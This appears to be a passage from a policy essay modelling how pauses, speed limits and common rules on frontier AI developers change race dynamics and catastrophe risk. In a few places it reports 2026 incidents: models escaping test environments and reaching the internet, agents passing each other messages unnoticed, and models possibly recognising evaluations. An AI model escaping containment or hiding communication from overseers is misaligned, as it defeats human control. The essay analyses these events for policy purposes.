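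| Share of the follower's pace that is its own | Time to draw level if the leader stops |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 7 months |
| 75% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9.5 months |
| 25% | 13 months |
| 0% | Never |

The shares are invented, but the time to catch up changes surprisingly little unless the follower depends very heavily on copying the leader. Even a follower that copies half of its progress takes only about two and a half months longer. Its pace afterwards changes more, because once it has drawn level it has nothing left to copy and continues at seven points a year instead of 14.

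Halving the leader's pace has a different effect from stopping it. If only a quarter of the follower's pace is independent of the leader, the follower slows to the leader's new speed and settles about 2.7 points behind. If half is independent, the follower closes in but never passes. If three quarters is independent, it overtakes the leader after about 19 months. So a moderate slowdown by the leader can slow everyone for a long time, provided the followers do depend on the leader.

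That proviso does not hold for the rivals that matter most to any one American company. OpenAI and Google do their own frontier research, have ample computing power and seem to be only weeks behind Anthropic. The essay's argument works only if all the American developers slow together, because if Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese developers could learn just as much from OpenAI.

The essay also points out that American companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress as much. This would preserve their lead, because followers would have less to copy while the leaders kept advancing. Such a pause works more like a restraint on rivals, so anyone judging a leader's offer to slow down should ask whether it covers training or only release.

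### The 2023 letter

The best-known proposal to slow frontier AI development set its limit at the leader's level. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

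The letter's wording covered everyone, but only OpenAI had a model at the limit. Google, which was training its Gemini models that spring, might have reached it within the six months. Everybody else could have carried on until they matched GPT-4. The letter therefore came close to restraining only the leader, though it would have done OpenAI little harm. GPT-4 remained the top model for so long that OpenAI would probably still have been ahead when the pause ended.

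Two prominent signatories were building AI themselves. Musk founded xAI the same month the letter came out, and its first model, Grok, followed in November 2023. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, released a family of language models in April. Neither broke the letter's terms, since these models were weaker than GPT-4. But both men gained from a limit that only a competitor had reached, which made it easy for critics to doubt their motives. The argument for a pause didn't depend on them, since the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

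No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he added that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for doing part of what the letter asked, so we can't infer what the letter achieved from OpenAI's behaviour that spring.

### Laws that reach only the largest developers

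Legislators have mostly set a size threshold and bound any developer whose model crosses it, rather than naming a leader. The threshold is usually based on the number of calculations used to train the model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

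California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly meet both thresholds.

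As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing power. That clause would have applied to some followers that thresholds based on training alone miss.

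The computing thresholds miss some models, such as DeepSeek's V3. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Efficient followers will keep falling below the thresholds in this way. If computing needs keep falling at the rate CNAS estimates, a developer seven months behind the leader needs only about 55 per cent of the computing power the leader used.

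These laws bind both the leader and its closest American rivals, so they are unlikely to change the order among those companies. They also don't slow anyone much, because they mainly require companies to assess risks and disclose information. In the running example, p would stay near 0.6. If the duties lowered rL from 0.30 to 0.29 and rF from 0.20 to 0.195, R would fall from 0.26 to about 0.252. The gain is small, but it avoids the selection risk of holding back one company. The fear that such laws will let a less careful developer win the race applies mainly to followers below the threshold, and it would become more serious if the duties began to delay training.

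### When a weak rule lowers safety

Opponents of partial regulation sometimes argue that it can make AI more dangerous. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove that this can happen in a simple model, but the rule that increases the danger applies to someone other than the leader.

The model has two companies. One creates a general-purpose AI and brings it to some level of safety. The other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medicine and can make it safer. Customers pay for the final level of safety, and the companies share the revenue. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount of work.

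The simplest version sets all prices and costs to 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the creator and the specialist each contribute 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.50 in the final product, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a safety of at least 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50. The creator can then do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist will still do so, because a profit of 0.005 is better than leaving the market. The creator's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

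The drop can be larger. With an equal split, the formulas of Laufer and colleagues imply that any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and the worst of them removes a quarter of the safety. Laufer and colleagues also prove that as long as each company gets a share of the revenue, however it is divided, some weak standard on the specialist backfires. A standard at or above the level the companies would reach anyway can't backfire in this way.

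Binding the creator has the opposite effect in this version. If the creator must reach 0.5, the specialist still adds its 0.25, and the product ends up at 0.75. If the regulator also requires the specialist to reach 1, safety is double its unregulated level and both companies earn 0.25, more than they did without rules. They couldn't have agreed on this without the regulator, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.75 once the creator had reached 0.5.

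For a leader whose models other companies build on, the result supports putting duties on the leader and is a reason not to put them only on its customers. It is much less informative about a leader and its rivals, because it assumes a single creator, which nobody can overtake while it obeys the rule. The extension of Armstrong's race above allows overtaking but has no customers. In both analyses, a modest requirement on one party can be worse than none, either because the creator leaves the work to somebody else or because the second team uses the leader's delay to win.

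### What happened when developers held back in 2026

Voluntary pauses are a rough test of what restraint at the frontier does, because some developers slowed and others were free to continue. There were several in the second half of 2026:

| Developer | Restraint | Date | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused frontier training | August | An unreleased model escaped its test environment |
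| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September, with training resuming on 1 October | A research model got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | Halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | November to January | Higher standards, with no incident |
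| Anthropic | Barred new frontier models from capability research for 14 days | Announced 30 November | To slow recursive self-improvement |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the August pause came with a shift of resources towards safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training. The September pause therefore improved safety somewhat, but the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had not verified the company's fixes for those.

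OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals didn't wait, and in November Anthropic and Google both released new flagship models about a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That model came out seven weeks after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

None of this shows that the pause caused OpenAI to lose ground or its rivals to speed up. Frontier models take months to develop, so Anthropic and Google had probably done most of the work on theirs before OpenAI stopped. We also can't tell from a release date whether a company had slowed its training. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the same month that it was holding back training of its successor. To measure the effect, we would need to know what each company had planned before the pause, and only the companies have those plans.

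OpenAI's reasons for considering a pause were mixed too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival laboratories, at a staff meeting in September. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing power. With chips already short, OpenAI would have given up less by pausing.

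The rivals that stood to gain from OpenAI's pauses weren't obviously safer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists breaches of outside companies by Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, which Google and Meta had disclosed by mid-September. These disclosures weaken the impression from the Center for AI Safety's earlier accounts that both had clean records. If every rival has the same kind of problem, one company's pause changes which company arrives first but doesn't lower the risk much by putting a safer one in front.

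Anthropic's delay is a better test of willingness, because no incident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix over 18,000 security issues. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. He considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

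The frontier usually advances 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. At the 29 points a year that METR found inside Anthropic, it amounts to about 3.3. The field is close enough that either amount could decide who is first. Anthropic's actual loss would probably differ from these figures, since it can continue with other research while it waits.

The 14-day wait is much milder. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The progress the company loses is roughly the length of the wait multiplied by the speed-up the new model would have brought. If the model makes research 10 per cent faster, the company loses about a day and a half of ordinary progress. If the model doubles the pace, it loses 14 days. The rule therefore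 restrains a company very little now and more when AI improves itself faster, which is when restraint would matter most. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for a law, so even he seems to regard 14 as a start.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. This step is harder to classify because it delays revenue but also gives distillers less to copy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the held-back launches "costly delays". The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, so it could afford a delay better than most. Its shares rose about 8 per cent that morning. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish restraint.

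It is too early to tell whether other developers will follow. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. A reasonable test in January would be whether Anthropic publishes the conditions it set for starting training and whether an outside evaluator confirms that it met them.

### The conditions developers attach

Developers usually say they will hold back only if their rivals do, or only while they can bear the losses. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic later delayed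 its training before either condition had been met, which is some evidence against his view. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's policy has a competitor clause. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay dangerous AI only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which takes the quote from Axios. The clause makes sense for a company that believes its rivals are worse. But a lead of a few weeks is hard to call significant, so the promise will seldom bind if leads stay as short as they were in 2026.

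A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause stricter than a plain right to match a rival, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

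The two clauses could trigger each other. Suppose a careless follower releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI then relaxes its own requirements and catches up with Anthropic, which no longer has to wait because it has lost its lead. Both companies would have kept their commitments, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for all three. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so it could also relax its rules because of a mistaken belief about a rival.

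Some people want a leader to stop without conditions. They argue that such a sacrifice would convince governments that the danger is real and put heavy pressure on the other laboratories to follow. Their opponents reply that a company can do this only once and would lose the customers, staff and political influence it needs to bring about a wider agreement.

In the running example, suppose the leader pauses and uses the time to lower rL to 0.25. If the rivals join in, the order stays the same and rF falls to 0.15, so R is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.21. If they race ahead instead, p falls to 0.4 and rF rises to 0.30, so R is 0.28. Without the pause, R is 0.26. The pause therefore lowers the expected risk if the chance that the rivals join is above 0.02 ÷ 0.07, or about 29 per cent. If they would ignore the pause without becoming more reckless, R falls to 0.22, so the pause lowers the risk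 even if they don't join.

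## Binding every developer by one rule

A common rule binds every frontier developer within its reach alike. It holds nobody back relative to the others, so p should stay roughly where it was, and any change in risk has to come from how careful developers are or how much time they have. Suppose that a rule cuts the risk of both the leader and its rivals by a third. With the worse leader of the running example,

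**R = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.133 = 0.173**

compared with 0.26 before. With the better leader, R falls from 0.24 to 0.16. It is a third lower in both cases, so the person deciding hardly needs to know who is worse. The expected saving is 0.080 if the leader is certainly the better developer and 0.087 if it is certainly the worse one. Over the same range, slowing the rivals goes from saving 0.02 to adding 0.02, and binding only the leader goes from saving nothing to saving 0.04.

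The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule that bound only the leader cut its risk by just a sixth. A common rule that cut everyone's risk by a sixth would bring R to 0.217, only slightly below the 0.22 from binding the leader alone. But the 0.22 assumes that the unbound rivals stay careful, and a common rule doesn't leave them free to take less care.

A real rule probably wouldn't cut every developer's risk by the same fraction, since a minimum standard requires the most change from the developers furthest below it. If a standard brought every developer whose risk was above 0.20 down to 0.20, R would be 0.20 whether the leader or its rivals were worse, and nobody would have to determine which was worse. This works only for dangers that a standard can measure, so a testing requirement does little about an owner who would use powerful AI to take power.

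### A developer beyond the rule's reach

Some developers may escape the rule because they are in another country or work in secret. Suppose the example includes one such developer, with a risk of 0.40 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving first. If the leader and its rivals keep the same chances relative to each other, the total risk starts at 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.274. If the rule cuts the covered developers' risks by a third without changing anyone's chance of arriving first, the total falls to 0.196.

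The odds may well change, because the outsider doesn't have to wait for anybody's tests. Let o be its chance of arriving first once the rule is in force. The total is then

**R = (1 − o) × 0.173 + o × 0.40**

which stays below 0.274 until o reaches about 44 per cent. The rule can more than quadruple the outsider's chance and still lower the risk. A weaker rule has less room. If it cuts the covered developers' risks by only a tenth, the limit is 24 per cent. The limit also falls if the outsider becomes more reckless once it sees a chance of winning. With an outsider risk of 0.50 and the original one-third cut, it is 31 per cent.

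### Why developers race when they share the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing companies to explain why developers wouldn't slow down without a common rule, even if that rule would make everyone safer.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety always gets 5 per cent, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what developers do, so a slower developer has more of it at each later stage. As a result, a developer that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing power takes only 22.1 months to complete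 the period, instead of 18.

Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model at all, which adds risk every month. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both kinds of danger, and it continues while capability research slows. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay lowers the total risk if the extra research removes more risk than the extra months of exposure add.

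Two incentives push each developer to go faster than is best for the three as a group. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but each developer counts only its own loss when choosing its speed. Speed also improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

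Gan works out how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) before a developer accepts it. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 per cent to the developer because the profits come earlier, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning improve. It counts only a third of the harm, so the hazard has to fall by three times the sum:

**Hurdle in a race = 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month**

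A common rule slows all three developers together, so nobody's odds change. All the harm counts, so the hurdle is only 0.25 per cent a month. The general formula for N developers is N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π, where d is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Here N is 3, d is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5.

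| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

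If the unlimited common rule also raised the share for safety research to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent. But spending 0.06 per cent on capability research is close to a freeze. Developers finish only because their computing power has grown nearly 3,000-fold after 69 months. The version that allows at most a year's delay is closer to what most legislators might pass, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47 per cent.

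One developer's restraint achieves about 27 per cent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. The other two slow down somewhat, but they still compete with each other, and either can cause the catastrophe. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of each company's value, they would instead speed up in response to a slight slowdown by the first.

Gan also finds that developers would voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace if all of them immediately published every capability finding. Each developer's research would then speed up everyone's models, so no one would gain an advantage by hurrying. In practice, a developer can gain a head start by publishing late or keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. In the example with an outsider, open publication could push o towards the level at which the policy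 stops helping.

### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then chose a value for κ that makes companies put half of their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the prize must be if developers race at that pace for these reasons, but it can't show that real developers race because of a prize.

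The common rule reduces risk by less when the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose the assumed pace.

The split between the two incentives also depends on the order in which Gan removes them. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. At the lower starting risk, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average. The 91 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much a smaller prize would lower risk.

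The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and Gan treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, each extra month would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

In 2023, Amodei saw little use for extra time because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a year of such research improves safety.

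The three developers in Gan's model are also equally dangerous, so the model has no selection effect. It supports a common rule because of how the rule changes incentives. This is separate from the argument that we may not know which developer is more dangerous.

### Standards, speed limits and freezes

Under a safety standard, developers must test or protect certain things but can set their own pace. A speed limit makes them wait or slow down, and a freeze stops all work beyond some level. The difference matters because developers can respond to a standard by racing harder. In Gan's model, making all three developers spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The chance would fall further, but they also raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using computing power that would have served customers.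 A speed limit that adds one year lowers the chance slightly more, with a fifth of the safety spending.

Four proposals from the autumn of 2026 cover most of this range:

| Proposal | Kind of rule | Legal force | Is the leader bound as tightly as the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Inspection, then agreed standards and speed limits | None unless governments act | Yes, if every frontier developer takes part |
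| White House Accord | Safety standard | None | On paper, but auditors may differ in strictness |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Freeze | Binding if it passes | Yes, and it reaches the limit first |
| Amodei's five principles | Safety standards and a speed limit | Binding if they become law | Yes, and perhaps more tightly |

In September, Amodei published a three-step plan that extends restraints to more parties at each step. First, each frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step treats the leader like everyone else only if its rivals also accept evaluators, so Amodei asks governments to require all frontier companies to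 do so. He doesn't intend the plan to halt training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers only safety practice. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI.

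The duties are the same for all six companies, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could both comply while facing very different scrutiny. The accord also has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from hurrying as before. The model doesn't cover how well the monitoring works. Good monitoring could still matter a great deal, since OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that the company's agents were leaving each other messages.

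The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The bill would stop the leader first, because the leader is closest to the limit. Smaller firms complain that a freeze locks in the current ranking, which disadvantages them even if the rule treats everyone equally. Unlike the bill's permanent ban, the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for in October 2025 would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported building it.

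### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay proposes a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
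- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Of the options, the waiting period most clearly limits speed. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would set a developer back about nine days of ordinary progress if its new model made research 10 per cent faster, and 90 days if the model doubled the pace. The wait also caps how quickly AI can build better AI. A company that could otherwise produce a new generation every month would be limited to about four a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

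That would prevent the most extreme acceleration but still allow a very fast one. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He has a point on the arithmetic. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the wait for a model that makes research 10 per cent faster would have to last ten years to delay its developer by one. The fifth principle could do much more, but Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

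The wait may restrict the leader more than its rivals, because the developer whose models help most with research loses most by leaving them idle. Anthropic's 14-day version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if a law copied that wording, a follower whose new model only matched the leader's could use it at once. Capability thresholds also restrict the leader first, and its rivals can keep advancing until they reach them too. These rules would narrow the lead and lower p somewhat, which helps only if the leader is the worse developer.

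Deciding who counts as a frontier company is hard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if their developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold matches the European Union's, so it would also miss efficient models such as DeepSeek's V3. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's reply to a related criticism, that Anthropic deliberately tries to slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

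The draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress is much weaker than what Amodei's essay proposes. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. By Amodei's account, the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, so regulators would have had to base their case on what the agents might do next.

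Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying, noting that this draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not at all about the officials who could shut it down. The narrow grounds and the involvement of a judge do offer some protection against an official who wants to punish a company, but a regulator that must wait for imminent mass harm can't limit how fast companies develop AI.

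The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions an alternative, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. A power over deployment alone wouldn't cover the internal tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, while Amodei's essay says that federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

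### Checking that everyone complies

A common rule preserves the developers' ranking only if all of them obey it. In Gan's model, a company that secretly speeds up while the others comply improves its odds just as it would in an open race. Amodei likewise argues that a single company that breaks a voluntary promise could endanger the public.

Some limits are much easier to check than others. An inspector can count chips, but the same chips serve customers and train new models, so a limit on research like Gan's requires knowing what the chips are doing. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Thresholds are more directly tied to the danger, but they depend on tests that models may recognise as tests.

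In the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies and says they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company had started a training run early, which no test of a released model could reveal. Fudenberg and Koh's work on hidden models suggests that evaluators still need somebody to act on what they find.

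Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. This is a strong argument against relying on thresholds, but a weaker one against the waiting period, because an inspector needs to know only when training ended and how the company has used the model since. The exemption for safety work complicates even that inspection, since research on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

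### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it hard for companies to agree on a slowdown without waiting for Congress. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models can look like such a limit. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

Some agreements between developers carry more antitrust risk than others. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standards development, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge fits those categories better than a shared release date does, and an agreement on prices would be riskier than either. But Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the regular meetings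 promised in the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns, even though the companies are to discuss only safety standards there.

It is also uncertain whether customers would lose from a slowdown. Under Gan's common rule, companies move computing power from research to serving customers, but better AI systems arrive later. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to calculate the net effect. The companies therefore can't simply tell a court that a slowdown would benefit consumers.

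A statute largely avoids the problem. If Congress sets a 90-day wait, each company can comply without agreeing on anything with its competitors. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, but in Gan's model that achieves much less. Amodei says that laws take too long and that companies should work together on standards in the meantime, but they would then be coordinating before a law protected them.

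### If China does not slow down

The most common objection in the United States to a single rule for every developer is that China won't obey it. President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The objection is about how much the rule raises o, which depends on how much it delays the developers it covers.

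We can make a rough estimate by treating Chinese developers as the outsider. Their 10 per cent chance of arriving first reflects uncertainty about timing, and a delay equal to their lag would make the race even. A simple S-shaped curve through those two points is

**Outsider's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 9^(1 − delay ÷ lag))**

Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, as Freedom Bunker reports. With lags of seven and 12 months, the rule stops lowering the total risk at these delays:

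| Cut in the covered developers' risks | Highest tolerable chance for the outsider | Longest delay if the lag is 7 months | Longest delay if the lag is 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One third | 44% | 6.3 months | 10.8 months |
| One fifth | 34% | 4.9 months | 8.5 months |
| One tenth | 24% | 3.3 months | 5.7 months |

Many safety rules would fit within these limits. In Gan's model, a rule that moved half of each developer's capability research to safety would cause a delay of only about four months. Holding back a model that speeds up research by 10 per cent for 90 days delays progress by nine days, so about 20 such waits would use up 6.3 months. If each model doubled the pace of research, two waits would use up nearly all of that time. The 69-month common rule adds more than four years, which is far outside the range, so it makes sense only if China accepts it too or has no chance of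 building such AI in that time.

Amodei answers the objection by arguing that the United States can slow China by other means, mainly export controls, and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The table partly supports him. Lengthening the lag from seven to 12 months would allow over four more months of delay under a rule that cuts risk by a third. But the controls have to work before developers can use the extra time, and the evidence on smuggling and rented chips gives some reason for doubt.

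The calculation assumes that only the first arrival matters. If a covered developer and the outsider both arrive, and either can independently cause a disaster, the total risk without the rule is 1 − (0.74 × 0.60) = 0.556. Cutting the covered developers' risks by a third lowers it only to 0.504. Most of the danger then remains until the rule also binds the outsider, so it matters whether a rival state would ever agree to it.

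### When two states would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines that question with a game in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, try to build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by C, which may be far greater than 1.

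Let v be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B measure how much a state gains in speed by racing against one that pauses. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

**C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × v − 1**

and it will pause even if its rival races when

**C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × v − 1**

A laggard faces a rival that is more likely to win, so its v is larger and it needs to fear a catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it pauses. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and both states have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to win (B = 1.5), the formulas give the following outcomes for different values of C:

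| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When two developers are level, trust matters under a wide range of conditions, because both would prefer a mutual pause but each will race if it expects the other to. When one has a large lead, it may be willing to pause alone, which gives the follower an opening to race. A common rule therefore has to bind the follower as well as the leader, since the follower gains more by breaking it.

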